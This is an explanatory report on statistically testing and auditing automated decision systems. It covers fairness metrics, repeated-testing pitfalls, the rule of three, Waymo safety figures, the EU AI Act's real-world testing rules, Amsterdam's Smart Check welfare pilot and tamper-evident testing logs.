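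Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores. They also showed that giving both groups the same average score conflicts with the other conditions when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that in that case only random selection can produce both equal selection rates and equal error rates, so the benefits office would have to replace its model with a lottery to achieve both.

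Smola and Smola add that no finite list of fairness tests can certify that a system is fair, because two groups can still differ in a way that the tests don't measure. They also show that approximate fairness remains possible, so the limits of testing are a poor reason not to measure at all. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says that "you can't have it all" and that stakeholders face difficult choices.

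The impact assessment should therefore name the measure the office uses and explain why. Roy and colleagues suggest choosing it by comparing the harm of each kind of error. For a sepsis alert, they give priority to missed cases, because a delay in treatment can kill. At the benefits office, wrong flags matter more to applicants. The entry could read, "We compare false positive rates, because a wrong flag can delay money the applicant is entitled to. We will accept a gap of at most one percentage point. For each group, we also report how often flags are right, the share of errors caught and the share of applicants flagged."

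With that limit, the model fails the test on 10,000 applications, because the whole interval for groups A and B (1.2 to 3.3 points) is above one point. The test on 1,000 applications is inconclusive.

If the office doesn't state its measure before testing, it could pick a flattering one afterwards. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. The model does not flag 94.8 per cent of clean applicants in group B and 97.1 per cent in group A. The ratio is 98 per cent, which easily passes the rule, although clean applicants in group B are 1.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

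A reviewer should also ask where the base rates come from, because no fairness measure can correct for biased ground truth. If investigators search the files of self-employed people more thoroughly, they will find more errors there, and the extra searching may explain part of the difference. Roy and colleagues cite a health algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

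### Testing until something passes

Suppose the model's true false positive rate is 7 per cent and the office will accept a measured rate of up to 6 per cent. In a test with 1,900 clean applications, the model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the office runs a new test after each failure and stops at the first pass, the chance of a pass rises to more than 20 per cent within five tests and to about 40 per cent within ten. The same problem arises if staff check the running rate every day and end the test as soon as it drops below 6 per cent.

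Few offices would run ten full shadow tests, but small choices can have a similar effect. Someone might leave out an unusual month, redefine a clean application or rerun the analysis with different software. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports what happened when fairness audits used different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit, 6 changed. None of the 43 whose interval excluded the limit changed. The researchers chose this split after seeing the results, and the verdicts share some records, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but a pass very close to the limit still deserves little trust.

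If the model hasn't changed, the office should combine all its tests. With 133 wrong flags in the first test (7.0 per cent) and 110 in the second (5.8 per cent), reporting only the second would be misleading, because together they give 243 of 3,800, or 6.4 per cent, which is a fail. If the provider has repaired the model, a new test on new applications is legitimate, but the file should still include the old result and explain the repair. An office that expects to need several attempts can set the maximum number in advance and use a stricter pass mark for each.

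Testing many groups at once produces false alarms. If an office compares 20 groups in independent tests at the 5 per cent level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of groups, so that each result must meet a 0.25 per cent standard.

The correction makes real gaps harder to detect, so an office could abuse it by adding dozens of groups that nobody is worried about. To prevent this, the office should list the groups before the test. Correction also can't fix an unreliable test. In simulations with 26 groups, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that two methods still produced far too many false flags after a standard correction.

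### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are so rare that they may not occur during a test. Suppose the office tests its letter summariser on 300 letters and it never leaves out an important fact. The true failure rate is probably not zero, but the office can work out how high it could be.

If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

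(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the 95 per cent upper limit on r after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 300 letters the limit is 1 per cent, which would mean up to 400 bad summaries a year if the office received 40,000 letters. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need to test about 30,000 letters without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

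The rule works only if the trials are independent and similar to real use. The system also has to stay the same, so the count should start again after a change that could affect the failure in question.

### How many miles make a car safe?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no more deadly, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

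More demanding claims require much more driving.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The measured rate is within 20 per cent of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers, with 80 per cent power | 11 billion | 161 million |

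Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove self-driving cars safe before companies sold them. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, which applies only if nobody dies. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately or say there were none in these miles, and it says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatality rates. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to meet RAND's benchmark. That benchmark also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

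The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 180 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so Waymo's true rate is probably between 0.6 and 0.8 per million miles, far below the human rate.

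More miles would do little to settle the remaining doubts, which concern how Waymo's cars were compared with human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, had to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers never report, and pooled results from many versions of its software. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in about 50 million miles up to 2024, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

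Legal minimums can be far lower than the distances in the table. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state approved rules in April 2026 requiring makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, and makers of heavy ones 500,000. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's figure for human drivers. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would have nearly a 40 per cent chance of finishing that distance without an injury crash. Testing over 50,000 miles can therefore reveal very bad systems but can't show that a car is safe. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also mentions stricter safety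 criteria for permits and wider data reporting.

Even hundreds of millions of miles of driving may include few examples of a particular situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

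Waymo's injury figures could not have shown this problem. Its benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The company also says the three cars that entered the closure did not hit or injure anyone, so a count of injury crashes would not have included them. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must now prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they return.

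For estimating how often the cars enter closures, the number of trials is the number of closures they have approached since the last relevant software change, regardless of miles driven. If they passed 300 without entering one, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Three cars that follow one another into the same closure don't count as three independent trials, because they run the same software and face the same cones.

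## Testing on the public before full deployment

If the benefits office's model did as well on the next 2,000 first-time applications as it did in the shadow test, it would wrongly flag about 95 people, while caseworkers would wrongly flag 152. The average applicant should therefore be better off in a pilot, but the office can't be sure of that, which is why it needs one. Caseworkers would not have flagged some of the 95. Those people would be harmed by a pilot whose evidence mostly helps the office and later applicants.

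European legislators put conditions on the test itself, such as informed consent. *Recital 141* of the EU AI Act justifies these guarantees by the possible consequences of testing for individuals. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instead exempted limited pilots from some safeguards.

### The testing plan and its approval

Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, a provider may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market, alone or with a deployer, if the test meets certain requirements. These requirements apply outside regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled test environments that public authorities supervise. A provider can't avoid them by calling the test research, because the Act's exemption for research and development excludes real-world testing, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The requirements may also cover shadow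 mode, in which staff ignore the system's output, because the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory and makes no exception for such tests.

The provider first writes a real-world testing plan, which describes:

- the objectives and methodology
- the geographical area, the population and the period
- the monitoring, organisation and conduct of the test

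This definition doesn't include a comparator, a pass mark or a stopping rule. The Act requires the European Commission to specify the plan's elements in more detail, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists enforcement for general-purpose models, sandboxes and the role of the AI Office among that year's priorities, but its headline items don't include the testing plan. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft on sandboxes, makes the testing plan part of a wider sandbox plan when the test takes place in one.

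The provider sends the test plan to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on the market) in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The European Union gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. A risky test could therefore go ahead because an authority that is still recruiting staff missed the deadline.

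The provider must also register the test in an EU database. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex IX*, the entry contains an identification number, contact details, a short description of the system, a summary of the plan and any suspension or termination. The provider must report the final outcomes to the authority, but the entry doesn't have to include them, so the public may never learn them. Tests of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go in a non-public section.

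The provider must also have a base or a legal representative in the EU, agree in writing with any deployer on who is responsible for what, and have qualified people oversee the test. It must appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. Poverty is not one of the listed causes of vulnerability, although it makes a late payment dangerous for the benefits office's applicants.

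### Consent and its side effects

The provider needs each person's informed consent before the test starts. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, it must first explain, clearly and concisely:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering for it
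- how to ask for the reversal or disregarding of the system's output
- the test's identification number and a contact for more information

The provider must date and document the consent and give the person a copy.

Consent must also be freely given, which is hard to ensure at a benefits office. Someone who needs the money for next week's rent may agree to anything on the form. The office could reduce the pressure by asking for consent on a separate sheet and not telling the person who decides the claim whether the applicant agreed.

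Consent can also distort the results. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants with correct applications agree to take part, but only 40 per cent of those whose applications contain an error. Of 10,000 applicants, 6,720 with correct applications and 160 with faulty ones would join, so the share of faulty applications would fall from 4 to 2.3 per cent. If the false positive rate and catch rate stayed the same, the share of flags that are right would drop from 35 to about 24 per cent, and the model would look worse than it is. The model can also look better than it is if people who struggle with forms tend to refuse, because the test will leave out some of those the model is most likely to flag wrongly.

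In law enforcement, a provider may skip consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. This seems to allow little more than shadow mode, because police who acted on a wrong match would harm someone. The benefits office probably couldn't use the exception, because the Act defines law enforcement as work on criminal offences by or for law enforcement authorities, and the office uses the model to find errors, many of which are honest mistakes.

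### Ending or undoing a test

A test may last no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it first notifies the authority and explains why more time is needed.

People can withdraw at any time and ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, although this doesn't affect what the testers have already done. Deletion makes the results harder to check. If 60 people out of 1,000 withdraw, the office should at least keep an anonymous count of how many the model had flagged. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether people left for unrelated reasons or because the test was hurting them.

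It must also be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The benefits office can cancel a flag and close a case, but its investigators will still remember any bank statements they read. Cancelling the flag is enough to meet a narrow reading of the requirement. An office that wanted to protect people would also plan for the consequences of a flag, for instance by having provisional payments ready before the first one.

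The provider must report any serious incident and act immediately to reduce the harm. If the provider can't do this, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so evidence of discrimination might qualify.

Market surveillance authorities can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections. Under *Article 76* of the EU AI Act, an authority can suspend a test, end it or order changes if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think the test breaks the conditions. The information can come from anyone, including an applicant or a journalist. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision. For tests inside a sandbox, it may waive the time limit and the condition on protecting people who are vulnerable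 because of age or disability.

### Cars and other regulated products

In July 2026 the European Union extended Article 60 to AI in one group of regulated products, which includes medical devices and toys. For a second group, which includes cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery, it added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act. Member states choose whether to allow tests of products in this second group. A state that does must adopt a national framework and notify the Commission before using it. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence presumably does not count as approval.

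The national frameworks must include most of the Article 60 conditions, such as consent, the time limit and the right to withdraw, but they can omit registration in the EU database and the requirement that outputs be reversible. Legislators may have left out reversibility because a collision can't be undone. Consent is also a poor fit for road tests, because the Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which describes a passenger better than a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

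California tests autonomous vehicles in stages, and the DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Those miles prove little about safety, but the stages limit how many people are exposed to a bad system before someone notices. The DMV can also restrict one kind of use, as it did with Waymo on freeways.

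The European rules have no such stages, so a provider could begin at full scale if the authority approved the plan. California doesn't require consent from other road users. The benefits office can both ask applicants for consent and start with a few branches.

### Testing rules that came before the requirements

Article 60 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The supervisory powers in Article 76 took effect on the same day. The July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the testing rules. A provider testing a hiring or benefits system before 2 December 2027 is therefore testing it against requirements that do not yet apply.

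This gives providers an incentive to skip public testing. A provider that tests a benefits model on the public in early 2027 needs an approved plan and the applicants' consent, but one that launches the model without testing it seems to need neither under the Act. The untested model may also qualify for the grace period for older systems. Data protection law still applies in both cases. The postponed part of the Act also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a provider might argue that Article 60 doesn't bind it yet.

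### How Amsterdam built and corrected Smart Check

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted a model much like the benefits office's. The fullest accounts are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which presents a joint investigation by journalists, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the investigation's methodology. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it couldn't legally share.

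When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

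The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each variable affects the score. It used 15 variables, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. In more than half of them, the application was labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applications in the real population. The city also admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation.

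The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch citizens, the opposite of the model's pattern.

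These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group, which was 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent for Dutch ones. The gap in false positive rates was much wider, at 43.9 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 25.9 per cent for Dutch ones. But 39.6 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent of those on non-Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, which group seemed worse off depended on the measure.

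The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on past data. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

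### The objections

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved of the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 and, in response to the council's comments, used fewer variables and dropped age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

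That is an objection to the purpose of the system, so no error rate, however low, could have resolved it. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, raised a more technical objection, warning that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

By then the city had extensive documentation on Smart Check. *Researchworthiness*, its machine-translated public entry in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment and a human rights impact assessment, among other reviews. It also describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

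### What happened in the live pilot

The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's Algorithm Register gives April to July. The accounts also differ on what caseworkers did. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. These accounts could both be partly right, because the register says an enforcement officer checked each application after the model had flagged it. But that check doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

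The model flagged more people than the old process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men, although the city had reweighted only by nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

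The 22 per cent gap is uncertain because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one person in ten. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in almost one pilot out of five. The gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants or more. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the city couldn't rely on its correction than that the model was biased against women.

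Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, similarly said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

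openresearch.amsterdam gives a different explanation, in which the pilot had positive results on the chosen measures and the city council's concerns ended it. Political concern clearly mattered. But the claim of positive results is hard to square with the rise in investigations and with de Koning's own doubts, so the journalists' account is more convincing.

The historical data had not shown that the model would flag too many applications and lose accuracy, or that its bias would reverse. Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a threshold that was too low for real applications, since so many of the training cases had been worth investigating. A higher threshold would have fixed that, and the city could probably have found one without affecting anyone by running the corrected model in shadow mode for a few weeks and counting the flags. Lighthouse Reports has no such simple explanation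 for the reversed bias.

By stopping, the city kept a model with no clear advantage over its caseworkers from affecting more people. But the process was still unfair, because the city returned to relying on the caseworkers, whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased.

### A testing plan for the benefits office

Amsterdam's pilot lacked a clean comparison with the old process. The benefits office can get one by randomly assigning consenting applicants to the AI system or the old process. Both groups then consist of people who agreed to take part, so refusals don't bias the comparison.

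| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do fewer people face a needless investigation when caseworkers see the model's flags? |
| Applications | 2,000 first-time applications at four branches; no renewals until the office has tested them in shadow mode |
| Period | At most six months |
| Method | For 1,000 applications chosen at random, caseworkers see the flags. A separate team handles the other 1,000 without them |
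| Expected result | 48 needless investigations with flags and 76 without, if the shadow-test rates hold and caseworkers follow every flag |
| Pass mark | Fewer needless investigations with flags, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero |
| Consent | Separate form with the Article 61 information; refusing or withdrawing does not affect the claim |
| Protection | Provisional payment if an investigation lasts more than 14 days; caseworkers record their own reason before opening a case |
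| Oversight | A manager outside the project can switch off the flags the same day |
| Reporting | The office publishes the results, refusals, withdrawals and any suspension, whatever the outcome |

| Stopping rule | Action |
|---|---|
| A serious incident, or a provisional payment more than three days late | Suspend the flags at once and help the applicant |
| More than 25 flags in the first 200 applications (expected: 16 or 17) | Suspend the flags and check the threshold |
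| 10 or fewer errors found in the first 40 investigations of flagged applications (expected: 17) | Suspend the flags and look for the cause |
| Group B, a fifth of applicants, makes up more than half of the first 30 needless investigations of flagged applications | Suspend the flags and run a larger shadow test |

After any suspension, a caseworker who can't see the scores reviews the open cases and closes any that have no justification besides the scores. Restarting requires a written explanation from the official who accepted the risk.

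The limit of 10 errors in 40 investigations is a compromise, because a stricter limit would catch more weak models but also interrupt more good ones. A model as good as the one in the shadow test would have about a 2 per cent chance of triggering the 10-error limit by bad luck. The chance would be about 41 per cent for a model no better than the caseworkers, with 28 per cent of its flags right, and 84 per cent for a model with only 20 per cent right.

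The rule for group B detects only extreme differences, because 30 cases are too few to reveal smaller ones. The office therefore has to compare the groups in a large enough shadow test before the pilot starts.

The office may stop a test early if it causes harm, but not if the results look good, for the same reason that it can't repeat one until the model passes.

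## What a testing log must record

The benefits office expects its pilot to produce 48 needless investigations with flags and 76 without. When the pilot ends, someone who had no part in it should be able to recompute the actual figures from the testing log and see which applications the office left out and why.

### Which rules require one

M-25-21 doesn't mention testing logs, so US agencies can comply with it by documenting their results. Under the EU AI Act, a provider's technical documentation for a high-risk system must include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", according to the European Commission's *Annex IV*. It must also cover the testing procedures, the metrics and the main characteristics of the test data.

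The word "all" seems to cover failed tests, so a provider whose model passed at the third attempt should file three reports. But the Act doesn't define a test log, so a provider could file a list of test dates and overall scores and argue that it had complied, even though nobody could recompute the scores from that list.

The Act exempts laboratory testing, but the provider will need its laboratory logs to prepare the documentation, so it should keep them from the first test. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the European Commission decides how much of a test log that form will require.

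These duties fall on providers, so Annex IV would not require the benefits office, as a deployer, to log its own shadow test. The office still needs the log because an official will rely partly on the 5 per cent figure when accepting the risk.

### The fields and a sample row

The table gives the entry for one of the 95 applicants whom the model wrongly flagged in the shadow test.

| Field | Sample entry | Why the log needs it |
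|---|---|---|
| Plan and pass marks | Plan 1.2 of 2 March 2026; at most 6 per cent of clean applications flagged, at least 60 per cent of errors caught | Staff could otherwise move the pass marks after seeing the results |
| System | Model 3.4.1; threshold 0.70; no prompt | An update during the test would mix two systems in one error rate |
| Date and place | 14 April 2026, 10.42; northern branch | A reader can see whether the cases came from one town or one quiet month |
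| Case | T-0417 | Gaps in the numbering reveal missing cases |
| Input | Fingerprint 9f3c…e21a; original in the case archive | The applicant may have corrected the form after the model scored it |
| Output | Score 0.81; flag | The score allows a recount at another threshold |
| Human action | Caseworker 12 did not select the case; she had not seen the score | This is the comparator |
| Ground truth | No error; investigator 7, 27 May, without seeing the score; investigator 3 agreed | A reader can check who decided, and how independently |
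| Subgroup | Group B, in a separate restricted file | Error rates by group depend on it |
| Exclusion | None | Every excluded case needs a row and a reason |
| Deviation | Second check nine days later than planned | Departures from the plan can bias a result |
| Incident | Payment four days late because of the check | The test itself can harm people |

An office should record the system version in every row, even though the system entry will be the same in most of them, because a provider can update a hosted model without notice. If the provider switched to a new version on the ninth day, the 5 per cent would be an average of two models, one of which the office can no longer use.

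Exclusions can change the result more than any other field. Suppose 2,060 applications arrived during the test and staff dropped 60 as too unusual. If all 60 were clean and the model had flagged 30 of them, the false positive rate would be 125 out of 1,960, or 6.4 per cent, and the model would fail the 6 per cent limit. As few as 21 wrongly flagged people among the exclusions could push the measured rate over that limit. A cautious office would apply the limit to the top of the confidence interval, and one wrongly flagged person would then be enough to exceed it.

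Some exclusions are legitimate, such as duplicate applications. For each excluded case, the office should still record the model's output and the investigators' finding, if it has them, so that a reader can add the case back and recalculate the results.

The log should contain decisions and findings, not just labels such as "false positive". For example, the summary of the shadow test doesn't show how many people both the model and the caseworkers wrongly flagged, which is why the interval for the difference between them was as wide as 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the log showed 60 such people, the model and the caseworkers would have disagreed on only 127 people, and the interval would narrow to about 1.8 to 4.2 points.

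When a tribunal overturns a finding, staff should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. They should also attach the calculation and a definition of every column. "No error" could mean that the form was perfect or that its mistakes didn't change the payment, and the two definitions would give different error rates.

For the language model that summarises letters, the system field must contain the full prompt, the settings and any tools, and the output field must contain the whole summary. If the office submits each letter five times, the log must have five rows per letter. Otherwise staff could record only the best summary.

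### Operating logs and how long to keep them

Once caseworkers start using the flags, the system records its own events in an operating log. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

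*Article 12* lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition with street cameras. They are:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

An auditor can't calculate an error rate from these fields. They don't include the faces that produced no match, so she can't count the people the system missed. They record which officer checked a match, but not whether the officer confirmed it.

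The Act lists no fields that a benefits model must log. The office could ask the provider to log the model version, input fingerprint, score and flag. It could then use the case number to add the caseworker's decision and the investigators' finding from its own files. The office would then have most of a testing log for flagged applications, but it would still need the random check of unflagged ones to estimate how many errors the model misses.

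Providers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Deployers have a matching duty under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits.

Keeping logs for only six months is too short for the benefits office. At its annual review, only about 1,000 of the year's 2,000 flags would still be in the log, and an applicant whose appeal reached a tribunal in the eighth month might find the record of her flag gone. The office could reasonably argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" has to cover appeals.

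Both duties also cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the organisation may have no log to keep, so its contract should require the provider to send regular copies. The AI Office can order companies to retain data, but only for the systems it supervises.

Providers must keep test logs much longer, because the logs are part of the technical documentation. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, cites Article 18 of the Act, which requires providers to keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

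### The unfinished logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, should eventually give providers more detail. Standards bodies voted on an earlier draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft.

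The table of contents in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition of the earlier draft, suggests what the standard will cover. Events in ordinary operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests, can trigger a log entry. So can human oversight and automated monitoring, for example when the monitoring detects an attack, unwanted bias or model drift. The draft also distinguishes required from recommended information and has a clause on third-party access.

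A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), connects this work to the AI Act. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and adds clauses on which events to log, retention, log protection and privacy. Smith explains that the European standards contain the mapping to the Act that creates a presumption of conformity. Under this presumption, authorities assume a provider complies with a rule if it follows the matching standard.

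No logging standard had been harmonised by October 2026. The Commission published the reference to the first harmonised standard that month, and it covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the logging duties start. A provider that waits for it will have little time to redesign a system that doesn't record the right events.

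AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, already has a guide to logs that providers can use. The guide's principles include integrity, authenticity, traceability, retention and deletion, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*. Both draft standards mainly cover events in a running system, so they probably won't settle what "test log" means in Annex IV.

### Protecting the log from later edits

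An office that wants its model to pass has a motive to edit the log. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. This stops most staff from altering the log, though an administrator may be able to switch it off or replace the whole file.

A cryptographic hash makes edits visible. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, like the input fingerprint in the sample row. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The office can link the rows into a chain:

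1. Calculate the hash of the first row.
2. For each later row, join the previous hash to the new row and calculate the hash of both together: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rowᵢ), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
3. At the end of each day, send the latest hash to someone outside the project.

If someone later changes row 417 from "no error" to "error", its hash and every hash after it change, so the last hash no longer matches the outside copy. Step 3 is essential because without that copy, the office could edit the row and recalculate the rest of the chain in less than a second.

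The hash shows that something has changed but can't restore the original, so someone else, such as the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor, has to hold a copy of the log. The office should also give that person its testing plan before the first result comes in, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

None of this proves that the entries were true when written. An investigator who is behind schedule may write "no error" without opening the file, and the chain will preserve that entry unchanged. A second investigator could recheck 60 randomly chosen files. If 5 per cent of all the findings were wrong, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

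The chain also can't reveal a case that staff never entered, or a trial conducted before the office registered its plan. Records that the testing team doesn't control are more useful for finding these. If the intake system shows 2,060 applications for those weeks and the log has 2,000 rows, the office has to explain the other 60. The provider's count of scoring requests could reveal an earlier test that the office hasn't mentioned.

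### Deletion, sensitive data and trade secrets

Data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, while auditors want them to keep everything. The office can mostly satisfy both demands because checking a figure takes much less data than checking a finding. A reader can recount the 95 using only the flag, the finding and any exclusion for each application, but may need the applicant's bank statements to check that a finding was right. The office can delete the statements once a reviewer has checked a sample and the time for appeals has passed. It can keep the data needed for the recount, without names, for as long as it relies on the result.

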